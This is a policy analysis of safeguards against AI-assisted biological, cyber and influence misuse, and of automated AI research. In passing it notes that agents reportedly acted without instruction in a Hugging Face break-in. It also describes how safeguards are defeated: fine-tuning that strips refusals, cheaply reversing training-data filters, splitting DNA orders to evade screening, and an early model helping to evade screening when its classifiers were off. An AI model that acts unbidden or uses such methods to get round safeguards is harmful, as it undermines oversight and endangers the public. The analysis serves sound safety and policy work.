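Developers are less reassuring about their newest models. Anthropic treats its Mythos 5 model as able to help people make known chemical and biological weapons. It judges that the model falls short of the same threshold for novel weapons, but says this is much less clear than it was for earlier models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that Fable 5 could also give a malicious user significant help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates both of its GPT-6.2 models High for biological and chemical capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes separate tests for a more serious level, Critical.

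These ratings are partly precautionary, since a company may assign one when it can't rule out the danger. They also depend on tests that can become outdated as models improve. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for help with novel weapons in May 2026, and urged it to develop new ones with outsiders. Repeating the 2025 laboratory trial with current models would provide better evidence than either the old result or the new ratings.

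Novices may also be the wrong people to study. A forum post, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, argues that AI help for experts matters more and will come first. If so, a trial of novices could give reassuring results while the danger from experts was already growing.

### Where each safeguard acts

| Safeguard | Where it acts | How it can fail | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
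| Provider monitoring | Requests and accounts | It doesn't recognise a harmful request | Ends |
| Filtering of training data | The model's knowledge | Someone puts the knowledge back | Remains until someone retrains the model |
| DNA screening | Orders for genetic material | It doesn't recognise a dangerous order, or the supplier doesn't screen | Unaffected |

The company that hosts a model can train it to refuse dangerous requests. It can also suspend accounts and run classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers and block harmful ones. Classifiers act within seconds, but they are still a form of monitoring because they block only what they recognise as harmful.

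A monitor would have many chances to catch a beginner who depended on a model. Participants in Hong's trial sent about 23 prompts a day, or roughly 900 over the trial. If a monitor had an independent 1% chance of flagging each prompt, it would almost certainly flag at least one. The real chance of flagging at least one is lower because a monitor that misses one request will tend to miss others like it. Flags also have to be accurate, and Anthropic says it is often difficult to tell beneficial and harmful uses apart.

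Hosting also lets a company correct its mistakes. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would help someone evade DNA screening. An early version of the model rarely refused when its classifiers were off. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every time. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers had compensated for a weakness in the model.

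### Keeping the knowledge out of the model

Filtering dangerous material out of the training text is a design-level safeguard. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested it in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats.

The filter searches each document for words on a list, such as "pathogen", and flags any document that contains at least two of them. The strict version removes every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text and 9% of a later, more specialised batch. In a milder version, a small AI classifier checks the flagged documents from the specialised batch and keeps the harmless ones, so only about 5% of that batch is removed.

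Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 advanced chips, which would cost about $11,500 at $4 per chip-hour. Filtering's share of the computing should be even smaller for a larger model trained on the same text, because the amount of text to filter stays the same.

The filtered models did about as well as the others in tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. On one kind of question about the removed material, they did no better than chance.

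The researchers then tried to undo their safeguard by fine-tuning the filtered models (training them further) on 305 million tokens, or word fragments, of the kind of material the filter had removed. The safeguard withstood up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as safeguards added after training.

That is a big improvement, but 305 million tokens is only about one part in 1,800 of the text used to train the models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that the computing needed to reverse the filtering would cost less than $100. The text may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for creating the family of datasets and tests that their dataset came from, and those datasets contain relatively harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.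 An attacker who already had good material would face a much lower barrier.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it in a document or through a search tool. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's processing of harmful text, helped, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone with a search tool could read the results without a model. That argument is fair for simple facts but weaker when a model can explain a difficult paper or combine several.

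Their tests measured factual knowledge, mostly through multiple-choice questions, and not how much a model could help someone in a laboratory. Filtering also seems to work for precise scientific facts but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text.

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences instead of text. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins, especially in the larger models, and had almost no effect on other proteins. But fine-tuning on the excluded proteins restored performance for at most about $80, even in the largest model. Protein sequences are widely available to researchers, so an attacker has less trouble finding data here.

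Newer methods may be harder to undo. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the training text and also suppressed the unwanted subject during training. In a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much text to restore medical knowledge as after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to a $100 attack, the computing would cost only $2,000, but collecting 20 times as much specialised text could be a serious obstacle.

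Other researchers are trying to remove dangerous material while losing less of the useful material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens, because discarding whole documents can also remove useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) confines the unwanted knowledge to particular parameters, which the developer can then erase. This method removed biology knowledge with less harm to other abilities than filtering did, and it worked better when documents were wrongly labelled.

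All of these models are far smaller than frontier models. The trend with size is encouraging, since Maiwald and colleagues cite two studies of text models with up to 5 billion parameters in which filtering also had a larger effect on larger models. Most frontier developers already do some filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities*. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned filtering had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked, so outsiders can't judge it.

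### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories often buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order. Some suppliers screen each order by comparing it with sequences from dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. They can do this without knowing whether the customer used an AI model, or which one.

Until recently, US rules relied on DNA suppliers to vouch for their own screening. In April 2024, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the White House required federally funded researchers to use suppliers that screen orders. On 5 November 2026, the White House replaced that framework with a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027.

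NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding must buy DNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify customers and report suspicious orders. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems by trying to get past them. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years.

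The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a laboratory. Except in limited offline use, a new machine must block any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised. This is close to a design-level safeguard because the machine blocks jobs by default, although the screening system still has to detect dangerous sequences.

The largest gap is that a company or individual without federal funding can still use a supplier that doesn't screen. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports other concerns from biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT noted that someone could divide a dangerous order among suppliers, each of which would see only its own part. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy doesn't cover machines already in use, and that people can alter an organism without ordering its DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to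 verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have enough money to do the work.

Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could close the gap. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) shows that the House bill has been with the Energy and Commerce Committee since its introduction on 31 August. Both bills will lapse if they aren't enacted before the new Congress begins in January 2027. NTI wants sponsors to combine them into one bill that covers every supplier selling in the United States, and to pass it early in the new term.

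Such a law has unusually wide support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026), dated 3 June (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). AI companies have an obvious interest in a rule that puts the burden on another industry. But leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, and manufacturers that already screen orders gain if their competitors can no longer save money by skipping the checks.

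The UK government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require suppliers to carry out screening, but the European Parliament and member states must approve it before it becomes law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

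Screening by only some DNA suppliers can protect less than it seems to. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to those that screen, about 72% of suppliers would catch a dangerous order. An attacker who picks a supplier at random would then have about a 72% chance of being caught, but one who knows which suppliers don't screen will choose one of those. Joshua and colleagues therefore want disclosures to leave some doubt about which suppliers are weak. A law that covered every supplier would make that secrecy less important.

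### What changes when the weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it without the developer's classifiers or account checks. The developer doesn't see the requests, so it can't notice a suspicious pattern or suspend the user. Users can also remove most refusals and other safeguards added after training with several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer.

The developer also can't correct a mistake in weights it has released, because nobody can recall the copies. If SecureBio had found the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra after a public release of the weights, OpenAI could have published a better version, but the old one would have remained available.

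A hosted model needs safeguards that work against today's attackers. An open-weight model also has to withstand attacks that people invent years later, possibly with the help of better models. When the evidence is unclear, waiting is valuable even though researchers lose six months of access, because a developer can host a model for six months and then publish its weights, but can't recall the weights after publishing them.

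### Which unknown decides the result?

Hong's trial gives a range for how much models help, but nobody has measured the probability of an attack by a beginner, so the p × L test has to use assumptions. Suppose that an outbreak would cost $1 trillion (about 110,000 deaths at $9.1 million each), that other checks stop half of all attempts (m = 0.5), and that the safeguard stops 30% of the rest (r = 0.3).

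Filtering can reduce only the risk that models add, while DNA screening can also stop people who never used a model.

| Yearly chance of an attack without AI | Chance of success with AI, relative to without | Yearly saving from filtering | Yearly saving from DNA screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.42 times | $0.6 million | $2.1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.74 times | None | $111 million |
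| 1 in 1,000 | 1.42 times | $63 million | $213 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.62 times | $243 million | $393 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1.42 times | $630 million | $2.1 billion |

If developers train five such models a year at $500 million each, filtering would cost about $21 million a year, or 0.83% of the training cost. With the trial's central estimate of 1.42, filtering is worth its cost if the yearly chance of an attack without AI is above about 1 in 3,000. With the upper estimate of 2.62, the break-even chance is about 1 in 12,000.

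The value of filtering therefore depends mainly on the risk that existed before AI, unless models give no help at all. Moving from 1.42 to 2.62 makes filtering about four times as valuable, while the range of base probabilities in the table changes its value a thousandfold. Changing the size of the loss has the same effect as changing the probability. More trials with novices can show whether models help, but not how many people want to cause an outbreak or how close they would get without AI.

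Publishing the weights can also change whether filtering is worth its cost. If provider monitoring raises m to 0.9 for a hosted model, filtering saves only $12.6 million in the middle case, less than it costs. Publishing the weights removes that monitoring, so m returns to 0.5 and the saving to $63 million. But if most attackers could restore the missing knowledge, r might be only 0.05, and filtering would save $10.5 million. Unlike the base risk, attackers' ability to restore the knowledge can be tested before release, by giving skilled testers a fixed budget and asking them to undo the filtering.

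### Medicine and open research

Knowledge about dangerous viruses is useful for making vaccines and treatments. The Fable 5 abilities that worry Anthropic could also help a researcher develop a medicine. The loss from filtering is clearest in protein models, because a model that poorly predicts how mutations affect viral proteins is less useful to vaccine designers as well as to attackers. The $21 million computing cost doesn't include this loss, which could be far larger if filtering delayed even one important vaccine.

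For hosted models, developers can avoid much of this loss. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users access to a separate database of sensitive knowledge that a filtered model can read. Developers could also confine the knowledge to removable parameters and produce two versions of a model, one for approved laboratories and one for everyone else. Neither method helps a scientist who needs full knowledge in an open-weight model, because a developer can't limit published weights to people with good intentions.

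Supporters of open research value open weights because outsiders can study and adapt the models, and because power spreads beyond a few companies. A ban on publishing frontier weights would remove all of these benefits, while filtering removes much less because people can still download and alter the model. O'Brien and colleagues published both filtered and unfiltered models so that others could study the difference, and many research groups could afford their filtering. A rule limited to frontier models would exempt small groups anyway.

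### Models from other countries

The strongest objection to compulsory filtering is that an attacker needs only one unfiltered model. If five open-weight models are about equally capable and four developers filter theirs, the attacker can download the fifth. A US law wouldn't bind a Chinese developer, and if the unfiltered model were Chinese, r for the American models would fall close to zero.

A filtering rule still helps if it covers the most capable open-weight model, because attackers then have to use a weaker model or wait for an unfiltered one that is equally capable. That advantage may last only months. An agreement among the few countries that produce such models would extend it, but governments would need to test one another's models to know that developers were complying.

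This problem affects DNA screening less, because the buyer needs physical DNA whichever AI model they used. Foreign suppliers can still ignore the rules, but a government can make screening a condition of selling in its market. Gronvall rightly adds that screening is only one of many tools, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. These would also help against natural outbreaks, which AI safeguards can't prevent.

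### Verdict

For hosted models, nobody knows how often a beginner would attempt an attack, or how much the newest models would help. The hazard is easy to localize because only a few companies run frontier models. Monitoring can give weeks of warning, because laboratory work is slow and a user who needs help will ask many questions. It costs money and sometimes blocks legitimate biologists, though trusted access can reduce that burden. Classifiers and refusals are feasible, and outside testers can check them. Hosted frontier models therefore warrant mandatory monitoring by the provider, with independent tests, while developers can choose whether to use filtering.

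For open-weight models, the frequency of misuse is just as uncertain, but a mistake lasts as long as copies of the model exist. A rule can bind the few frontier developers before release, but not the people who download the model or developers in other countries. The provider gets no warning of misuse. Filtering the training data adds less than 1% to computing costs, but also causes an unknown loss to medical research. It works in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, though an attacker with suitable data can undo it cheaply. Open-weight frontier models therefore warrant mandatory filtering and an independent attempt to undo it before release. If that attempt succeeds, the developer should keep the model hosted and not release the weights. These rules don't stop someone who uses a foreign model, so DNA screening should be compulsory for every supplier.

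## Cyberattacks and influence campaigns: misuse handled mostly by monitoring

DNA screening protects people whichever AI model an attacker has used. Governments can protect computers in the same way, by making them harder to break into. They also have far more experience with cyberattacks, because these happen every day and most do limited damage. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handles about four nationally significant incidents a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026).

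The skills used in cyberattacks and influence campaigns also have many honest uses. To get a flaw repaired, a security engineer often has to show that an attacker could exploit it, and writing a fake article for propaganda takes the same skill as writing a real one. People start these attacks on purpose, unlike July's break-in at Hugging Face, where agents acted without instruction.

### What the autumn 2026 figures measure

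On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using programs that let an AI model carry out an attack step by step, which developers had originally built to test an organisation's defences. They ran these programs on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. The link to AI is fairly firm because the NCSC identified the tools, but it gave no count, so the size of the rise is unknown.

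Three weeks earlier, British officials had said that companies were finding far more software flaws but that attacks had not risen to match, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*. Both statements can be true, because reports of September's attacks may have arrived late, and AI-assisted attacks can become more common without raising the total if existing attackers have switched to AI tools.

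Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to *Double Trouble* (2026), and 303 in all of September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The daily rate therefore rose about fivefold. However, companies file these reports, and one attack on a shared service can produce many of them. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes an attack on 13 November that affected about 2,200 companies through a single supplier. If each company filed a report, that attack alone produced more than the 2,094 reports the commission received between April and mid-October.

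The Japanese figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so they may also understate the problem. Observers think AI tools helped in many of the breaches, but the published figures don't separate those breaches from the rest, so the link to AI is weak.

The FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure, including government and police, since at least October (*Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government*, 2026). An executive order requires the bureau to call AI "super intelligence", as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, so the term doesn't mean that the attackers' systems are smarter than people. The FBI recognises these attacks by signs such as very fast decisions, quick changes to requests that fail, and file names containing "artex",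 after the attack tool ARTEX. Such signs are good evidence that AI tools took part, but the bureau named no victims and gave no count. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

None of these sources shows how much of the rise AI caused, but the NCSC's findings are more useful for deciding how to respond. The agency found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, that their tools were noisy enough to detect easily, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. AI did make the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and the agency warned that future tools may be harder to detect.

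### Removing hacking skill from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The weights became public on 4 November, according to Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. During training, Moonshot had noticed that the model was getting steadily better at breaking into software, although nobody had set out to teach it this skill. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced the skill to security-related text in the general training data and security tasks among the model's practice exercises. It removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the general coding material.

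Moonshot then compared this version with one trained without the cuts. Each version had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

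The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3%. If an attack needs three such exploits in a row and their outcomes are independent, the cuts lower its chance of success from 74% to 53%. A criminal who will accept any victim can try another when an attack fails.

Attackers can also choose another model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, by Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks. An attacker who picks the better of V4.1-Flash and the released Kimi therefore loses less than five percentage points compared with a Kimi whose hacking skills were not cut.

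Filtering biological knowledge out of small models worked much better than filtering out hacking knowledge, probably because a model can't easily work out a biological fact it has never read, but it can learn how programs fail from ordinary code. Removing hacking skill completely might therefore require removing much of the coding ability that customers want.

The cuts also affect defenders. A company using the released model on its own software could demonstrate about 810 out of 1,000 exploitable flaws like those in the test, compared with 905 for the uncut version. The real loss may be smaller, because a programmer can often repair a flaw without first building a working attack.

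Suppose attackers using a model would cause $1 billion of losses a year, but monitoring prevents half of them, and defenders use the model to prevent $600 million of other losses. If the developer weakens both uses by 10%, society saves $50 million and loses $60 million. Deeper cuts make the result worse, because both amounts grow in proportion. Removing a general skill is worthwhile only if the skill helps attackers more than defenders, after allowing for the attacks that monitoring stops.

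Moonshot argues that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, gave some support to the general point when he said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in one month. But *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that his colleague Dave Chismon expects attackers to gain more for now, because defenders can't yet use AI as freely. A hospital, for example, can't let an AI agent experiment on systems its patients depend on, whereas an attacker loses little if an agent crashes the target's server.

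Providers of hosted models can give approved security teams fuller access, so cuts to open-weight models may hurt defenders less than the example suggests. Teams that can't send their code to another company would still be worse off.

A reduction of 9.5 points is too small to justify requiring every developer to make the same cuts. Moonshot's comparison is more valuable than the protection the cuts achieved, because few developers have published a test of the same model with and without such material. Maier suggests that others could report the same comparison. A law could require it for open-weight frontier models. The law could also require an independent tester, since Moonshot designed and ran its own test.

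### Strengthening the target

A mandate can apply to the target of an attack instead of the model. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) covers most products with software or a network connection, from baby monitors to operating systems, but exempts some that have their own rules, such as cars and medical devices. Makers must sell products without known exploitable flaws, choose secure default settings and protect against unauthorised access. They must provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. These are largely performance requirements. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

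The Act as passed starts its monitoring duties before its design duties. From 11 September 2026, makers must report any flaw in their products that attackers are already exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The design duties start on 11 December 2027.

Buyers can't see how well a router resists attack, just as they can't see how well a building resists earthquakes, so they have little reason to pay extra for security. Protection is also fairly cheap to include from the start. In its 2022 proposal for the Act, the European Commission estimated compliance costs of up to €29 billion for products with a turnover of €1,485 billion. That is about 2%, roughly double the figure for improvements to American building codes.

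If a more secure design adds 2% to the price of a €100 router, it costs the owner €2, or 40 cents a year over a five-year life. Suppose a break-in would cost the owner €200 and has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, for an expected loss of €2 a year. If monitoring averts none of that loss and the design averts 60%, the design saves €1.20 a year, three times its cost.

Regulators can't predict which router an attacker will choose, so the law has to cover all of them. Unlike asteroid impacts, attacks on digital products are frequent enough to justify the expense of such a broad requirement.

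A manufacturer can repair a million routers overnight with one software update, whereas building owners in San Francisco had to send contractors into each weak ground floor. But updates stop when the manufacturer stops supporting the product. The design duties also exempt products sold before December 2027 unless the maker substantially changes them, so many weak devices will stay in use for years.

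However, an attacker who finds a flaw in a popular router can use it against every copy in the world, while an earthquake damages only one region. The Act therefore has to require continuing updates, whereas a building code applies mostly during construction.

Secure products can't protect customers who leave a password or digital key exposed online. The NCSC warned that an AI tool can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. A separate EU law, the NIS2 Directive, requires operators of essential services to manage risks like this.

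### What account monitoring catches and misses

Security updates can't protect people from false news, so defending against influence campaigns depends more on monitoring the people who run them. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind two campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents and ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they worked for. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists.

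A company that hosts a model can see what each account asks for and when. One request for a political article is harmless. If 20 accounts request articles by the same invented journalists, investigators have reason to look for the articles online and for links between the accounts. They can then ban the whole group and warn the websites that published the articles. A safeguard inside the model would have trouble recognising this pattern from a single conversation.

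The bans didn't prevent the campaigns from reaching the public. About a dozen outlets had published or republished nearly 100 articles under the seven invented names, and some of the Russian claims had spread far enough to draw official denials. OpenAI could close the accounts but not the fake research centre, and the operators could switch to another company's model or to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. OpenAI can report only the campaigns it finds, so its report doesn't show what share it misses.

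The harm from AI-written text seems to have been modest. The Iranian campaign's AI-written social media comments appeared to draw little attention. The Russian claims spread further, but that campaign also had a real office and staff.

This misuse would be hard to design out of a model, because removing the ability to write a persuasive article would remove much of what people use the model for. A milder design rule in the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. Marking can help with images, but anyone can paraphrase a text until the mark disappears.

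### Reporting harm so that others can prevent it

Account monitoring shows each company only the misuse of its own systems. Adverse-event reporting would combine what different companies see. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence et al., 2025) proposes that companies and users report harm or near misses involving AI to a central body, under a system modelled on those for medicines, aviation and cybersecurity.

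| Existing US system | Who reports | Deadline or protection | How reports lead to changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines and medical devices | Manufacturers must, while doctors and patients may | Doctors have legal protection for voluntary reports | Recalls and new warnings |
| Aviation near misses | Pilots and others may | Anonymous reports and protection from some penalties | Shared lessons |
| Automated driving | Developers must | Within one day of a crash | Recalls and software repairs |
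| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, under a 2022 law | Covered companies must | Within 72 hours | Warnings to other companies |

Under the proposal, AI developers would have to report a short list of severe events, such as security breaches and safety-critical failures. Users and companies that build on the models could report lesser harms voluntarily. Regulators would extend the list as they learned more, because starting with a broad one could overwhelm the agency with trivial reports. A central office would pass each report to the agency with the relevant expertise. For example, reports about medical devices would go to the Food and Drug Administration, and reports about cyberattacks would go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

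Agencies would then look for patterns, warn other companies, and order recalls where the law allows. Outside researchers would have access to anonymised data. One partnership between academics and regulators found harmful reactions to cancer drugs that clinical trials had missed, and its findings led to new warning labels. In a CISA pilot, warnings to more than 7,600 organisations led them to fix over 3 million weaknesses.

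Reports can also lead to design mandates. In the 1930s a medicine that its maker had never tested for safety killed more than 100 Americans, and Congress then required evidence of safety before sale. Gailmard and colleagues expect lawmakers to learn from AI reports where existing powers are too weak and where a feared harm is rarer than they thought. Learning from reports suits frequent, limited harms but is a poor way to learn about a disaster that would kill millions the first time it happened.

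Companies may hide events that could get them sued. The proposal would therefore protect companies from punishment if they report promptly and honestly, unless they had been wilfully negligent. Protection from regulatory fines is sensible, but blocking victims' lawsuits as well would weaken another reason for companies to be careful.

Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that a count of reports doesn't show how dangerous a system is unless regulators also know how much people use it. If one model produces 50 reports from 10 million conversations and another produces 100 from a billion, the first is 50 times more dangerous per conversation. Reporting also depends on someone recognising the event. Victims of cyberattacks often can't tell which model the attacker used, so providers would need to compare victims' reports with their own account records.

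Reporting is too slow to help the first victims. If companies have 72 hours to report a breach, an attacker who breaks into a new company every hour could reach 72 more before the first report is due. The FBI therefore advises organisations to let software automatically block stolen passwords and disconnect infected machines, and to have staff review these actions afterwards.

### When monitoring would no longer be enough

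Attacks on critical infrastructure could become too fast and too harmful to be handled mostly by monitoring. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting British critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and linked about 75% of them to foreign states. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on such systems within two years. On 1 December the agency reported that two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC advises organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours.

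Suppose an attack on the power grid has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a power failure that would cost $50 billion, for an expected loss of $500 million a year. A design safeguard, such as a physical device that blocks dangerous commands or manual controls that work without the network, costs $150 million a year and averts half of the loss that monitoring misses. If monitoring averts 80% of the expected loss, the safeguard saves only $50 million a year and isn't worth its cost. If faster attacks reduce the share that monitoring averts to 10%, the safeguard saves $225 million a year and is worth having.

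Open-weight models are a second threat to monitoring because they are becoming more capable and no provider watches them. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute found that one such model, Kimi K3, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. But Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. If open-weight models catch up with the best hosted ones, banning accounts on hosted models won't stop attackers who download an open-weight model instead.

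Removing a dangerous tool after its release achieves little. The software site GitHub took down ARTEX on 8 October. According to ThreatRoundup, 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels had been counted by late November, and 7,596 of them first appeared after the takedown. Some belonged to researchers and security testers, but the tool clearly kept spreading.

For open-weight models, a delay before release may be more practical than removing their hacking ability. Moonshot says that Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability remains below that of closed models that have been public for at least three months. A law could require that an open-weight model not exceed the hacking ability of closed models that have been available for a set period. Defenders could use the closed models during that time to find and repair flaws. The rule would need an independent test and cooperation from the countries where open-weight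 developers work, and it would help only if defenders installed the repairs.

### Verdict

Cyberattacks and influence campaigns are frequent, and each usually does limited harm. Attackers and victims can be anywhere, but regulators can identify model providers and product makers. A single attack may leave minutes to respond, but campaigns last for weeks, so detecting one can protect later victims. Removing hacking skill from a model also takes it from defenders, and Moonshot's cuts had only a small effect. No one knows how to remove a model's ability to write propaganda without removing its ability to write. Secure products are feasible, authorities can test them, and securing new ones may add about 2% to their cost. For this kind of misuse, AI models therefore warrant monitoring, with compulsory reporting of serious events, while design safeguards should be mandatory for the products and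 infrastructure that attackers target. Governments should reconsider if attacks on critical infrastructure become too fast for any response, or if open-weight models match the best hosted ones at hacking.

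## AI that builds its successors: proposed limits on automated research

Defence against AI-assisted hacking depends on people repairing flaws before attackers exploit them. Repairing them in time would become harder if AI sped up its own development. AI companies already use their models to help develop the next generation by writing code, running experiments and finding bugs. Several proposed laws would limit the extreme form of this, recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same.

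### How research could outrun its checks

AI starts to build its successors by taking over more of the research. According to *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026), Anthropic's models write more than 80% of the code that the company adds to its software, up from a few per cent in early 2025, and AI leads 26% of its AI research and development. Research doesn't necessarily speed up as much as code output. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain.

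When AI speeds up researchers, AI progress speeds up by a smaller factor. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress. A model's capability depends on how much computing its developer used for training and how efficiently. Researchers improve only the efficiency, which would have to rise two to three times as fast as before. They also need computing to test their ideas. If labour and computing matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten times because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

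A tenfold speed-up only doubles progress, which is somewhat reassuring. But better models can speed researchers up further, and superintelligence arrives within a year under what Cotra calls a naive extrapolation. This would require the feedback from better models to keep outweighing shortages of computing and ideas.

Human review can fall behind automated research. Suppose a company runs 1,000 experiments a month and its reviewers can examine 500 of them carefully. If AI raises the number to 10,000 and the reviewers work no faster, they examine only 5%. The company could use AI reviewers, but these may have the same blind spots as the models they check. An unnoticed flaw in one model could then affect its successor. Ginns and colleagues point out that safety rules for nuclear power, aviation and finance depend on people being able to understand the work, follow its pace and hold someone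 responsible. Recursive self-improvement undermines all three of these conditions.

### What Google and Anthropic have found

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the lab attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing and organisational investment. FutureSearch notes that the model card also lists the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

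On 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are compatible if AI's help only offsets the growing difficulty of research, leaving the rate of progress unchanged. The situation may also have changed since the October report. A company also has reason to emphasise AI's contribution when discussing its products and the limits of that contribution when discussing safety.

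The 88% figure doesn't measure speed. If a programmer spends ten minutes steering a change that once took two hours to write, a person still contributes to every change, but the work goes 12 times as fast.

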